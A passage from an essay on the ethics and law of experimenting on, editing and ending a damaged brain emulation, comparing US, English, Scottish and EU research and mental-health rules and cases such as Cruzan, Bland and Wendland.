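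*Medical research involving adults who cannot consent* (2007), a guide from Britain's Medical Research Council, puts the participant's interests ahead of any potential benefit to others. Taken literally, this would rule out every study that doesn't help the person in it. Researchers couldn't take blood from people with advanced dementia to learn how the disease progresses, and later patients would be worse off. Most lawmakers have compromised by letting a proxy agree to research that might help the participant and limiting the risk of research that won't.

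The same argument for allowing some research applies to emulations, since engineers can hardly learn to repair damaged ones without studying any. But unlike new cases of dementia, which will occur whatever researchers do, new damaged emulations will exist only if laboratories keep making them. It would be unfair to ask Mara's emulation to take risks for future patients whom the laboratory could choose not to create.

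### Approval and consent

American research rules separate approving a study from agreeing that a particular person will join it. The Common Rule, the main federal policy on human research, defines the two separately (Code of Federal Regulations 2020). An institutional review board decides whether the study is worth doing and whether its risks are reasonable for the people who might join. A "legally authorized representative" decides whether a patient who cannot consent should join, and has to keep reconsidering that decision because she may find the study harder than anyone expected.

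The review board that approves a study should not also consent to it on the patient's behalf. A board has to give weight to the knowledge a study will produce, but a representative should not trade the patient's interests for that knowledge. A board is also inclined to think well of a study it has just approved, and if it missed a risk then, it will probably miss it again when consenting. It may never meet the patient. Rothblatt's suggestion that a review board could act as guardian and consent to a mind's creation has all these problems.

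English law lets a researcher rely on a committee's approval instead of an outside opinion only in an emergency. If a patient needs urgent treatment and the research cannot wait, a doctor outside the project can agree to the research. If there is no time to ask such a doctor, the researcher may follow a procedure that the committee approved in advance, but only while the urgency lasts.

### Five sets of rules

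The Common Rule leaves the choice of representative to state or local law. According to U.S. Department of Health & Human Services guidance archived in 2012, most states had no law specifically about consent to research. Where no law applies, the current rule accepts anyone the institution's policy would accept for ordinary treatment. Institutions can be stricter. Boston University's *Legally Authorized Representative for Research* (2017) let next of kin agree to procedures that might directly benefit the patient, while a proxy the patient had appointed for research could agree to whatever the appointment specified. Mara could have made such an appointment before her scan.

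In 1998 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC), which advised the US president, objected that federal rules specially protected some vulnerable groups but not people with mental disorders. *An Overview*, the first chapter of NBAC's report, describes an earlier federal committee's concern about unpleasant, risky studies that offered such people no benefit. NBAC proposed a national panel to review the riskiest studies, and wanted to let people authorise a type of research in advance, after somebody had explained the risks to them.

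The government never turned these proposals into regulations. It also didn't adopt proposals from the 1970s for the "institutionalized mentally infirm", although it largely adopted a parallel set for children. Relias Media's *Protect research subjects who have mental disorders* explains that critics found the proposals for institutionalized people too restrictive, and that they appeared just as patients were leaving institutions. The Common Rule now requires additional safeguards for people with impaired decision-making capacity but doesn't specify any.

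Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, nobody consents for the participant in England and Wales. A committee approves the project, and the researcher then consults someone who cares for the person or takes an interest in her welfare, but not professionally or for pay. If there is no such person, the researcher nominates someone unconnected with the project. This person, called a consultee, advises on whether the participant should take part and on what she would probably want if she had capacity. Only the advice about what she would want can block the research. If Mara's daughter said that a study would frighten the emulation but that Mara would have loved to be studied, section 32 would not oblige the laboratory to stop. If the emulation is a new person who has never had capacity, there may be no answer to what she would want.

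In the EU, Article 31 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) covers trials of medicines. The rules for medical devices, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, set very similar conditions and might suit software better. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in 2024, is an ethical code without legal force of its own.

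| | Who agrees for the person | Risk allowed without direct benefit | Weight of the person's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule (US) | A legally authorised representative | No fixed limit, but the board must find the risks reasonable | No specific rule for adults who lack capacity |
| NBAC's proposals (US, never adopted) | A legally authorised representative | Minimal, unless the national panel approved or the person had authorised such research in advance | Decisive in all circumstances |
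| Mental Capacity Act (England and Wales) | Nobody, but a consultee can block participation | Negligible, with no significant interference with freedom or privacy | Any apparent objection stops the procedure, unless its purpose is to protect the person from harm or discomfort |
| EU Clinical Trials Regulation | A legally designated representative | Minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment | Binding if the person can form an opinion and assess the information |
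| Declaration of Helsinki | A legally authorised representative, with the person's own assent if she can give it | Minimal risk and burden | Researchers should respect it |

None of these rules covers an emulation today. The Common Rule, for example, protects only living individuals, and Mara is dead. But suppose a legislature extended all these rules to emulations and treated Mara's emulation as an adult who lacks capacity.

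The effect of the five-year research contract that Mara signed would depend on which rules applied. Section 34 of the English Act covered people who had joined a project before the research rules came into force and then lost capacity. It allowed regulations that let researchers continue, but only with information or material they had obtained before the loss. Under a similar rule, the laboratory could study Mara's scan and any recordings from her lifetime, but the contract would not authorise new experiments on the emulation.

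Article 31, by contrast, applies only to people who neither gave nor refused informed consent before losing capacity. The laboratory might argue that Mara's signature means Article 31 does not protect the emulation. That argument fails if the emulation is a different person from Mara or if her consent was not informed.

### When refusing research would end the emulation

A hospital patient whose proxy refuses a study still gets ordinary care. Mara's emulation has no care separate from the experiment, because it runs on the laboratory's research computers. If a grant pays for those computers only while the emulation takes part in studies, and its proxy refuses a memory test, the emulation could be switched off.

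Her husband, who wants it to run, would then agree to almost anything he thought better than deletion, so his consent would show very little about whether the test was acceptable. Her daughter, who wants it stopped, might refuse a harmless study for that reason alone. Both would be deciding whether the emulation should exist, although the laboratory had asked them only about a memory test. A representative who was supposed to have authority only over minor risks could end the emulation by refusing.

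Tying continued running to participation can also defeat the limits on risk. If a review board counts continued running as a benefit of taking part, every experiment counts as directly benefiting the emulation, and the stricter limit for research without benefit never applies. The laboratory could defend frightening the emulation every evening by pointing out that it would otherwise not be running. A board can avoid this by assessing each procedure separately, which research ethicists call component analysis. It would count only what the memory test itself does for the emulation, not what the laboratory offers in return for permission.

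Existing rules partly separate care from participation. Under sections 32 and 33 of the English Act, a researcher who has to withdraw someone from a project need not stop the treatment she has been receiving in it if stopping would put her health at significant risk. If running an emulation counts as treatment, the researcher could keep running it after it left the study, but these sections do not require him to. The Common Rule requires researchers to tell participants that they will not lose benefits to which they are "otherwise entitled" if they refuse, but an emulation may not be entitled to anything. Article 31 is more useful, because it bans incentives for participants and their representatives. Offering Mara's husband another year of running time in exchange for his consent looks very much like an incentive.

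To make the separation real, someone would have to guarantee that the emulation would keep running before anyone asked its proxy about research. The laboratory could pay several years of running costs into an independent fund before the scan, and the fund could confirm to the proxy in writing that refusing would not affect the money. This would make scanning more expensive, and some laboratories would do less of it. That seems acceptable, since a laboratory doesn't have enough money for an emulation if it could keep one running only with a proxy who always agreed to research.

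The guarantee would have to cover the emulation's speed, surroundings and visits as well as its electricity. Otherwise a laboratory could run an emulation slowly in a bare room if its proxy refused tests, and offer it a garden and a better body if the proxy agreed. The proxy should know that these conditions will stay the same whatever they decide. The laboratory should also need permission to use the logs it keeps for the emulation's care as research data. Without that rule, it could collect much of the data it wanted while telling the husband that the emulation was not in a study.

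Even a generous guarantee would leave some pressure on the proxy. If only this laboratory might learn to restore the emulation's memory, her husband will not want to offend its researchers. Families of patients with rare diseases face the same pressure when the only hope is an experimental drug. With the guarantee, at least, refusing a single test would no longer be fatal. But the guarantee becomes less useful as the fund runs down, so somebody should settle what happens next well before the last year.

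### Recording without interfering

Suppose the emulation's continued operation is secure, and the laboratory asks to store the activity of every simulated neuron for a month to find out why the emulation's memories fade. The emulation's experience would not change, but the study might still count as "intrusive" research in England, where the term covers any research that would be unlawful without consent if done on a person able to give it. Lancaster University's *Involving adults who lack capacity in research* (2025) gives observations and the processing of personal data as examples.

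This study would meet the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requirement that research concern the condition that impairs the person, or its treatment. The physical risk is negligible, but complete recordings would threaten the emulation's privacy. A committee could reasonably approve the study if the laboratory encrypted the recordings and analysts extracted only the measurements they needed. With those safeguards and the necessary agreement from a proxy or consultee, all five sets of rules would probably permit it. Because the recording offers the emulation no direct benefit, a university with Boston's policy might still reject Mara's husband as proxy unless she had appointed him for research.

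If the laboratory instead wanted the recordings to learn how people recognise melodies, the English and EU rules would forbid the study, however safe it was, because it would have nothing to do with the emulation's damage and the laboratory could ask someone able to consent. A lucid copy started from the same scan might be an ideal volunteer. The Common Rule has no such restriction for adults, so a board could approve the study and her husband could agree to it.

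### A memory test that frightens it

The laboratory next proposes to read the emulation ten words and ask it to repeat them. In a trial run, it could not repeat them and became frightened for several minutes. The researchers say that this does no lasting harm because the emulation soon forgets the test, but forgetting the fear afterwards does not make it less intense at the time. An emulation with a few seconds of memory may even be worse off than a patient who can remind herself that the test will soon be over.

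American regulations define minimal risk by comparison with the harm or discomfort of daily life, or of routine physical and psychological tests. A memory test is routine, so a hurried board might approve it with little scrutiny. Comparing the test with the emulation's own daily life would be worse, because its evenings are already frightening and the laboratory could use that to justify frightening it more. The board should compare the emulation's actual reaction with the ordinary discomforts of a healthy person's day. The EU comparison with standard treatment can't be made yet, since no standard treatment exists for a damaged emulation.

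If the results would help only other emulations, the English rules would almost certainly forbid the test, and the EU regulation and the Declaration of Helsinki probably would too, because several minutes of fear is more than a negligible or minimal burden. NBAC's proposals would have required the national panel's approval, since Mara could not have authorised the test in advance without someone to explain its risks. Under the Common Rule, a board could approve the test if the knowledge seemed important enough, and her husband could agree to it. If the results might guide a repair to this emulation, all five sets of rules could permit the test, provided the likely benefit justified the distress.

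If the emulation turns away or says "no" when it hears the first word, the English Act requires the researcher to stop. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* confirm that this applies to any signs of resistance, except where the procedure protects the person from harm. If the emulation indicates in any way that it wants to leave the project, the researcher must withdraw it without delay. NBAC would also have made the emulation's objection decisive, and the Declaration of Helsinki calls for researchers to respect dissent. Article 31 binds the investigator only if the person can assess information about the trial, which Mara's emulation cannot do. Its representative could still withdraw it, but would have to be watching. The Common Rule leaves the decision to the board and the representative.

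The EU's higher standard has some merit when a study could help the person. Patients with dementia sometimes push away a nurse for reasons unrelated to the study, and a researcher who always stopped might deprive them of a useful treatment, so the objection is worth looking into. But when the study offers the person no benefit, mistaking a startled reaction for a refusal loses only some data, so the English rule seems better for the emulation.

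The emulation's poor memory also makes its objection easy to evade. A researcher could come back every two minutes until it happened not to resist. NBAC would have allowed researchers to approach people again after a refusal if they took care to avoid coercion, but it was thinking of people who could remember the first conversation. The emulation's refusal should go into its record and stand until the proxy has a reason to think its attitude has changed.

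### A thousand restarts

Finally, the laboratory wants to save the emulation's state one evening and run the emulation from that state a thousand times, varying the wording of a question. It would stop and discard each run after ten minutes. No run could suffer for more than ten minutes, but together the runs would contain almost seven days of experience. If the emulation was frightened when the laboratory saved its state, every run would begin frightened.

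The limits on risk apply to each participant, and it isn't clear whether the runs would count as one participant or many. If they are all one participant, a committee should consider the whole week of distress. If each run is a separate participant, the laboratory could describe the burden on each as small, but it would still have to justify using a thousand participants, as researchers must justify the number of people they enrol in an ordinary trial.

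Discarding the runs may be the greater harm. Supporters of emulation would disagree about whether this caused a thousand deaths or only erased ten minutes of memory each time. A committee that can't tell who is right has no basis for calling the risk negligible or minimal. So the English rules, the EU regulation and the Declaration of Helsinki would not permit the experiment unless it might benefit the emulation itself, and even then the committee would have to weigh the discarded runs against that benefit. NBAC's national panel could have approved the experiment. Under the Common Rule, a local board would decide whether the knowledge justified the risk.

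If the fortieth run asks to stop, the laboratory might withdraw that run and start the forty-first. But all the runs begin in the same state, so one run's objection is strong evidence that the others would object too. Under the English rules, a consultee who heard about the objection could conclude that the emulation would decline to take part, and end the whole experiment. The laboratory should therefore tell the proxy about every objection as it happens, including any from runs it has discarded.

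Letting emulations leave the experiment without being shut down also becomes very expensive here, because the laboratory might have to support a thousand of them indefinitely. It should secure the money for each run before starting it, which in practice would mean starting very few.

The laboratory should first try methods that don't run the whole emulation. It could analyse existing recordings, or run only the simulated circuits involved in memory, which might be much less likely to feel anything. Article 31 currently requires this kind of restraint, allowing a trial only if researchers cannot get comparable data from people able to consent or "by other research methods". The December 2025 text of the European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, available from the Council of the EU, would delete that condition. The proposal was still before committees of the European Parliament in September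 2026, according to Inf'OGM's *Ongoing european legal initiatives*.

The German Medical Association (2026) welcomes a related part of the proposal, which would require researchers to weigh the risks of excluding vulnerable people from trials against the risks of including them. That makes sense for a new dementia drug, because doctors may not know how to use it safely if it has been tested only on healthier volunteers. But a damaged emulation would lose very little if the laboratory studied part of its memory circuitry instead of restarting the whole emulation a thousand times.

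## Who may authorise changes to an emulation's mind

Suppose the laboratory's research leads to a possible repair for the memory of Mara's emulation, and her husband wants to try it. He may not be able to authorise it. American relatives often consent to brain surgery for an unconscious patient, but the law permits some brain operations only if the patient herself consents, and others only if a judge approves.

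The right comparison depends on what the change would do. Engineers might want to relieve the emulation's distress, correct a known scanning error, restore an ability by guessing at what the scan missed, or alter its preferences or character. These may look like the same job to an engineer, because each means changing numbers in a file. One edit can also have several of these effects. For example, weakening a simulated stress hormone might calm the emulation and also make it care less whether Mara's husband visits. A proxy needs to hear about every effect the engineers expect, including unwanted ones.

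### Relieving distress

A proxy who makes ordinary medical decisions can agree to a painkiller or a mild sedative. Engineers could do something similar for an emulation by reducing activity in the simulated circuits that produce fear, and a proxy could presumably agree to a small reduction.

A drastic reduction would be more like electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain to treat severe depression and some other disorders. In England and Wales, section 58A of the *Mental Health Act 1983* allows doctors to give it to an adult who cannot understand it only if an independent doctor first certifies that it is appropriate. Except in emergencies, the patient's attorney or court-appointed deputy can block the treatment, as can a valid refusal she made in advance. By analogy, Mara's husband could veto a drastic calming edit but could not authorise it alone.

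The laboratory might also remove the signs of fear without removing the fear itself. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe an imaginary company that trains an emulation, Emma, for work. They point out that the company has an incentive to prevent Emma from appearing to suffer, which is different from preventing her suffering. An advocate for Mara's emulation should therefore compare recordings of its brain activity from before and after the edit.

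The fear may also have a cause that someone could fix without editing the emulation's mind. The *Mental Health Act 2025* will require clinicians to evaluate the alternatives before giving treatment under the older Act, and to help the patient take part in the decision. An engineer with a similar duty would have to try company in the evenings, or a different simulated room, before reducing the emulation's capacity for fear.

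In an emergency, English doctors can skip some of the 1983 Act's safeguards to relieve serious suffering, provided the treatment is neither hazardous nor irreversible. If the laboratory saves the emulation's state before an edit, it can undo the edit by restoring that state, but this also erases everything the emulation has experienced since. The laboratory could therefore argue that an edit is reversible after one night, but the argument is weaker after a year, when undoing the edit would erase a year of the emulation's life.

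### Correcting a known error

Suppose the tracing software lost a bundle of nerve fibres between two slices, and the original images clearly show where the bundle goes. Reconnecting it would resemble surgery to remove a blood clot, where the surgeon knows what is wrong and what a healthy brain looks like, and a proxy can consent.

If the emulation is Mara, the repair gives back something she lost. If it is a new person, the missing bundle is an error only in that it makes the emulation differ from Mara, and the proxy needs a better reason for the repair than making the emulation more like her. The repair might let it follow a conversation, which would be a good reason, but it might also restore Mara's memory of her diagnosis.

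The proxy should also ask who claims that the error is known. A laboratory that wants to avoid outside review has a motive to describe a guess as a correction, so an independent engineer should check the images.

### Restoring an ability by guesswork

The images may show no error. The emulation might forget because the scan didn't record the rules by which Mara's connections strengthened with use, and engineers would then have to invent replacements for them. Bradley and Saad imagine engineers setting many of Emma's parameters to averages from thousands of brains. Her thinking is incoherent at first, and after long trial and error it resembles dreaming or psychosis. Mara's emulation would start with far more of one person's brain than Emma does, but engineers might fill its gaps the same way.

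The nearest medical equivalent to changing an emulation's mind is probably experimental brain stimulation. In a 2007 trial, surgeons implanted electrodes in a 38-year-old man who had been in a minimally conscious state, with only intermittent signs of awareness, for six years after a head injury. He still could not communicate reliably after two years in rehabilitation and four in a nursing home, so surrogates consented to the trial for him. The Food and Drug Administration and an institutional review board had approved it.

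*Behavioural improvements with thalamic stimulation after severe traumatic brain injury* (Schiff, Giacino and colleagues, 2007) reports that the researchers expected the man to benefit because brain scans showed that his language network had largely survived but his brain was much less active than normal. They stimulated the central thalamus, a region that helps keep the rest of the brain alert, and spent 18 weeks finding the best settings. For the next six months they switched the stimulator on or off every 30 days, without telling the man or the staff assessing him whether it was on.

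With the stimulator on, he was fully alert more often and was better at chewing and swallowing food and at movements such as bringing a cup to his mouth. His ability to name objects did not differ significantly between the on and off periods. Neither did his communication scores, perhaps because they were already near the top of the scale. But he had spoken his first intelligible words soon after continuous stimulation began, after speaking none in 33 earlier assessments. His family said the most important change was that he could interact with people consistently.

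Joseph Fins, the medical ethicist on the team, thinks doctors owe such patients an attempt at treatment. Fins (2016) describes an obligation to restore communication to patients whose neural networks are intact but underactive. In Relias Media's *New hope for minimally conscious patients*, he objects to the "therapeutic nihilism" that leaves most of them with little more than custodial care. If nobody could consent to experimental treatment for a patient who cannot speak, a rule meant to protect her would deny her treatment that might help her communicate. Schiff and colleagues, who include Fins, want families acting as surrogates to weigh the possible improvement against the burdens before consenting, guided by what the patient said she wanted before the injury.

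Later results have been less encouraging. *Deep brain stimulation and spinal cord stimulation for chronic disorders of consciousness* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews an analysis of 49 patients at seven centres. Only seven patients significantly recovered awareness. All seven had received their implants within a year of injury, when some patients recover without one. The analysis found too little evidence to conclude that stimulation changed the long-term course of recovery. In a review of 92 patients, 18.2% suffered adverse events such as infections or seizures. A non-randomised study at one hospital found a much bigger benefit, but its doctors may have chosen patients who already had better prospects. Liu and colleagues conclude that the treatment is still experimental.

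Another reported concern is that a patient might become more aware of her limitations without being any happier. A proxy for Mara's emulation should take this risk more seriously than any other. The emulation cannot dwell on its situation with only a few seconds of memory, but with an hour it might understand that Mara is dead and that her daughter wants to stop it, then forget and have to learn both facts again.

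The 2007 trial supports letting a proxy agree to an uncertain repair after independent review. But the stimulator activated circuits the man already had, whereas the engineers would be adding something the emulation lacks. They should have to show that their invented rules work in isolated circuits before anyone asks the proxy to approve using them in the whole emulation.

### Changing preferences or character

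Section 57 of the 1983 Act covers surgery that destroys brain tissue, or the functioning of brain tissue, to treat a mental disorder. The patient must consent, and an independent doctor and two people who are not doctors must all certify that she understands the operation and has agreed to it. The doctor must also certify that it is appropriate. These rules apply whether or not the hospital is detaining her. Except in emergencies, a patient who cannot consent cannot have the operation, whatever her relatives, guardian or doctors think. If she consents but loses the ability to understand the treatment before it is complete, the law treats her as having withdrawn her consent.

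Deleting part of an emulation's simulated brain would be the obvious equivalent of surgery that destroys brain tissue. Permanence does not seem to be the only reason for the English rule on such surgery. *The Mental Health (Hospital, Guardianship and Treatment) (England) Regulations 2008* extend section 57 to surgically implanted hormones that reduce male sexual drive. These implants destroy no brain tissue, and their effects can wear off, but like the surgery, they may change what a person wants. This suggests that an emulation's preferences deserve similar protection even if a laboratory can restore the deleted part from a saved state.

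Scotland makes an exception for patients who cannot consent. Under section 236 of the *Mental Health (Care and Treatment) (Scotland) Act 2003*, they may have neurosurgery for mental disorder if they do not resist or object. An independent doctor must certify that the operation is in the patient's best interests, and two people who are not doctors must confirm that she cannot consent and does not object. The Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, must then approve it. Doctors cannot avoid this procedure by relying on their general power to treat adults who lack capacity, according to the Scottish Government's *Mental Health (care and treatment) (Scotland) Act 2003: Code of Practice* (2005).

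Some courts have also limited relatives' power to authorise sterilisation. In Marion's case in 1992, the High Court of Australia ruled that parents could not authorise the sterilisation of their intellectually disabled teenage daughter unless the operation was part of treating a disease. Otherwise a court had to decide, because the risk of a wrong decision was significant and the consequences would be grave. The judges also recognised that the interests of parents and child might conflict.

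All of these reasons apply to changing an emulation's character. Mara's husband might want it to be more like her, and the laboratory might want it to enjoy memory tests. Though he would be acting out of love, he would still be asking engineers to reshape someone to suit him. Bradley and Saad count this sort of intervention as brainwashing. In their story, the company deletes Emma's inconvenient beliefs and repeatedly frightens her when she thinks unwelcome thoughts, until the company's values feel like her own.

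They object mainly to changes that serve somebody else, but a change of preference can also help the patient. Suppose a fault gave the emulation a compulsion to scratch its simulated skin until it hurt, and only a change of preference would stop it. Under the English rule it would have to go on scratching, because it cannot consent to the change. The Scottish procedure seems better here, because a court can approve the change, which cannot go ahead if the emulation resists. No proxy or court should be able to approve a change of character for the convenience of the family or the laboratory.

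### Why its approval afterwards proves little

If engineers made the emulation enjoy memory tests, it would probably approve of the change. Its approval would not show that the change was good for it, because the change itself would have produced the approval. Bradley and Saad discuss an extreme example from Schwitzgebel and Garza, in which designers make a conscious spacecraft called Sun Probe want to plunge into the sun, and it knows they did this and joyfully approves.

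An emulation cannot consent in advance to changes that engineers must make before it can consent. Bradley and Saad call this a start-up problem. They also want stronger evidence of consent when a procedure mainly benefits others, as with donating a kidney to a stranger.

Bostrom and Shulman warn that people may fail to foresee the drawbacks of changing their own motives and then refuse to change back, because their new motives make them want to stay as they are. One safeguard they suggest is letting an earlier saved state of a mind observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. This could work for an emulation that was lucid before the edit, but the earlier state of Mara's emulation is as confused as the present one and could not judge the edit. A lucid copy started from the same scan might take its place, though it would be judging for somebody else.

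Psychiatrists have faced a milder version of this problem for decades. Alan Stone argued in 1975 that doctors could justify some compulsory treatment on the grounds that the patient would later be grateful for it. His critics could reply that the treatment itself might produce the gratitude. Yet few people would dismiss the thanks of a woman who has recovered from delirium, since her recovery also made her able to complain about the treatment.

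The best defence of repairing an emulation's memory is that the repair gives it the ability to object and to take the decision back from its proxy. This distinguishes the repair from an edit that makes the emulation enjoy tests, which removes a reason to object. English law already has a similar rule for electroconvulsive therapy. If a patient regains the ability to understand the treatment partway through, the certificate that allowed doctors to proceed without her consent generally lapses, and they have to ask her.

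This defence holds only under certain conditions. The engineers must not add a preference for the laboratory while repairing the memory, and somebody independent should inspect the edit to check. The laboratory must also be willing to reverse the repair, or the emulation's right to object has no effect. Even then, only emulations whose repairs succeed can give thanks. If nine repairs leave emulations too damaged to speak and the tenth works, the laboratory will still have one grateful emulation to cite.

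Recovery may also stop partway. Fins argues in *Mosaic Decisionmaking and Reemergent Agency after Severe Brain Injury* that patients who have partly regained communication are neither clearly competent nor clearly incompetent. He proposes a "mosaic" approach, in which neither the patient nor a surrogate makes every decision. A partly repaired emulation might decide who visits and whether to continue a treatment it can feel working, while its proxy still decides on further edits.

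### Trying the change on a copy first

Engineers can test a repair on an exact copy of the patient, which no surgeon can do. The laboratory would pause Mara's emulation, start a copy from the saved state and edit only the copy. Because the two are identical when the trial begins, the result would predict the emulation's response much better than a trial on other patients could. If the copy became psychotic, the engineers would know not to make the same edit to the emulation.

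A copy made to test the edit would start out psychotic, with the same fears and the same need for protection as the emulation. The only reason to experiment on it instead would be that the laboratory had labelled it the copy. The trial would make the emulation safer by creating a second patient who also needs a proxy. Mara's husband is a poor choice for that role, because he would be tempted to let the copy take risks for the sake of the emulation he already knows.

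When engineers want to test a memory edit on a copy before trying it on the original emulation, the copy's proxy should ask whether the edit would be justified if no other emulation stood to benefit. If the chance of giving the copy a memory that works is worth the danger, the proxy can agree for the copy's own sake. If the engineers consider the edit too dangerous to try on the original, it is too dangerous for the copy, which would face the same danger. Testing it on the copy anyway would make the copy a research subject taking a serious risk for somebody else, which most rules on research without consent forbid.

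Bradley and Saad argue that benefits do not generally cancel wrongs. They borrow Schwitzgebel's example that getting a colleague a pay rise does not entitle you to punch them. They are replying to a defence of Emma's treatment, which holds that her life is good overall and that the realistic alternative was never to create her. The laboratory might similarly argue that the copy cannot complain about the terms of the trial because it owes its existence to the trial. Bradley and Saad also object that saving backups to avoid destroying emulations creates more minds wrongfully.

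For anyone who regards copies as branches of one person, testing an edit on a copy is like giving a patient a new drug for a week to see how she responds. That might make the risk easier to justify, but the branch that received a bad edit would still be the one to suffer.

A laboratory could also misuse copies to manufacture approval. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies would let experimenters find a mind's psychological weaknesses and then exploit them in every other copy. More subtly, a laboratory could test fifty versions of a repair on copies and choose the one whose copy was most grateful and cooperative, much as it might choose a compliant proxy. The result would be much the same as if an engineer had edited the emulation's preferences directly. To prevent this, the laboratory should register every trial and what it will measure in advance, and give the advocate the results for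 all fifty copies.

Someone must also decide, before the trial begins, what will happen to a copy if its repair fails.

### Repairing the memory of Mara's emulation

If the images show a lost bundle of fibres, Mara's husband could agree to reconnect it after an independent engineer had confirmed the error and the advocate had been given time to object. If a court had appointed a guardian with power over treatment, the guardian would decide instead. The laboratory could save the emulation's state, repair the emulation directly and watch it closely for the first few evenings. It would not need to test the repair on a copy first, because it would already understand the correction.

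If the engineers are guessing at the missing rules, the husband's agreement should not be enough. Reviewers from outside the laboratory should first see the rules work in isolated memory circuits. If the repair then seems worth trying for the emulation's own good, the proxy must choose between editing the emulation directly and testing the repair on a copy first. Testing on a copy makes a safe repair more likely, but it is acceptable only if the copy has its own proxy and enough money to keep running.

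In either case, the laboratory should decide beforehand what counts as success, rather than rely on whether the emulation seems pleased. It might require the emulation to hold a question in mind for five minutes, to recognise the husband's voice as reliably as before, and to be frightened on no more evenings than it is now. The advocate should also check that the emulation's likes and dislikes have not changed in ways that suit the laboratory. If the emulation used to turn away from memory tests and now asks for them, the engineers should have to explain why.

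Somebody also has to plan for the first day the emulation can remember what people tell it. Mara's husband may be the right person to explain that she died and that it is an emulation, but he should not have to do it alone, or before anyone has checked that it can remember the explanation.

Suppose the repair works, and after a month the emulation asks the engineers to undo it because it was happier not understanding. A patient can ask to stop a medicine that keeps her lucid, even if she will then be unable to ask for it back. Because the choice is serious, an assessor should test the emulation's capacity strictly and make sure it knows its lucid month might be erased. If it has capacity, Mara's husband has no authority to keep the repair in place.

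## Who may keep an emulation running, pause it or delete it

Suppose the engineers find no repair for Mara's emulation. Her husband wants it to keep running, and her daughter wants it stopped. Courts have heard similar disputes about patients who would die without a ventilator or feeding tube, and the rulings depend heavily on whether the patient is conscious.

### Patients who will never wake

Nancy Cruzan's car overturned in Missouri in January 1983, and her brain went without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes. She survived in a persistent vegetative state, with reflexes but no sign of awareness, and experts thought she could live another thirty years with a feeding tube. Her parents asked the hospital to remove the tube. The main evidence of her wishes was that she had told a housemate she would not want to live unless she could do so "at least halfway normally". A trial court approved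 the removal, but Missouri's highest court reversed that decision because it required clear and convincing evidence that she would have refused the treatment.

In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Missouri's standard by five votes to four. The majority assumed that a capable person has a constitutional right to refuse artificial feeding, but held that because a patient who lacks capacity can't exercise that right herself, a state may demand strong proof that her proxy is doing what she wanted. The majority also reasoned that a court that wrongly keeps a patient alive may be able to correct its mistake later, if medicine advances or new evidence of her wishes turns up, but can't do so if it wrongly lets her die. The judges did not doubt that the Cruzans loved their daughter, but they thought that relatives who cannot bear to watch a hopeless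 life continue are "not entirely disinterested".

In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), judges in the House of Lords allowed doctors to stop feeding a similar patient. Anthony Bland was 17 when the crush at Hillsborough football ground in 1989 destroyed the higher functions of his brain. His family and doctors agreed that continuing treatment was pointless, but a coroner warned his consultant that stopping might be a crime, so the hospital asked the English courts whether it could stop. The Official Solicitor, who represented Bland, argued that stopping would be murder.

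Lord Goff, whose reasoning two of the other judges adopted, thought the court had to decide whether prolonging Bland's life by this treatment was in his best interests, not whether dying was. Bland could feel nothing and would never improve, so the treatment did not benefit him and there was nothing to weigh against stopping it. Goff added that doctors should consult relatives, but that relatives could not dictate the decision.

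The judges in Bland's case recommended that hospitals bring such cases to court for the time being. *An NHS Trust and others v Y* (2018) concerned a man in his fifties who never regained consciousness after a cardiac arrest. His wife, children and doctors all agreed that tube feeding should stop. The UK Supreme Court held unanimously that the law did not require them to get a judge's permission, partly because tube feeding is medical treatment and doctors may stop other life-sustaining treatments without going to court. But it said that someone should apply to a court if the decision is finely balanced, or if doctors or people close to the patient disagree. Under that rule, a family as divided as Mara's would still go to court.

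Mr Y died before the ruling. An expert who reviewed his records afterwards thought doctors needed to assess him for longer before they could reliably call his condition permanent. Agreement between a family and the doctors doesn't guarantee that the diagnosis is right.

### Patients who are awake

Robert Wendland crashed his truck in California in 1993 while driving drunk. After several months in a coma, he woke with severe brain damage. At his best he could catch a ball, choose a coloured block on request and steer an electric wheelchair with help, but he couldn't speak or swallow safely. His wife, Rose, approved surgery three times to replace his feeding tube and refused the fourth time. The hospital's 20-member ethics committee backed her unanimously, without speaking to Robert's mother or sister. His mother and sister found out about the plan, apparently from an anonymous phone call,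 and went to court.

Robert's family remembered remarks he had made before the crash. His daughter recalled him saying that he would not want to live if he could not feed himself, talk or provide for his family. His doctor had also asked him questions, which he could answer by pressing a button on a device that said "yes" or "no". Robert indicated that he was in pain, was angry and wanted no more therapy. When the doctor asked whether he wanted to die, he did not answer.

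In *Conservatorship of Wendland* (2001), the California Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Rose, who was by then Robert's conservator, California's term for an adult's guardian. The ruling covers conscious patients who left no formal instructions and chose no proxy. A conservator may withdraw life-sustaining treatment from such a patient only with clear and convincing evidence that he would have refused it, or that stopping is in his best interests. Like the majority in Cruzan's case, the court reasoned that a decision to stop treatment, unlike a decision to continue it, can't be reversed. It also feared that a well-meaning conservator could otherwise end a patient's life because she found its quality unacceptable. Robert's remarks were too vague to meet the standard, and he had made some of them after a night of drinking. He died while the judges were considering the case.

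The California judges in the Wendland case knew of no American decision that had let a guardian stop feeding a conscious patient. In a very similar Michigan case, the court required proof that the patient had made a serious, consistent decision about "these exact circumstances", or ones very like them. Californians still disagree about how widely the Wendland ruling applies, according to Santa Clara University.

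British judges don't require a particular level of proof of the patient's past wishes, but they too start with a strong presumption in favour of life. David James, a musician in his late sixties, entered hospital in May 2012 and caught an infection that left him dependent on a ventilator. He had a stroke and painful muscle contractures. Doctors classed him as minimally conscious, but he kissed his wife, smiled as he turned the pages of a newspaper and seemed to enjoy videos on his son's phone. The hospital asked for permission to withhold three invasive treatments, including resuscitation, if his condition worsened. The trial judge refused. James then deteriorated sharply, and the Court of Appeal gave permission. He died ten days later.

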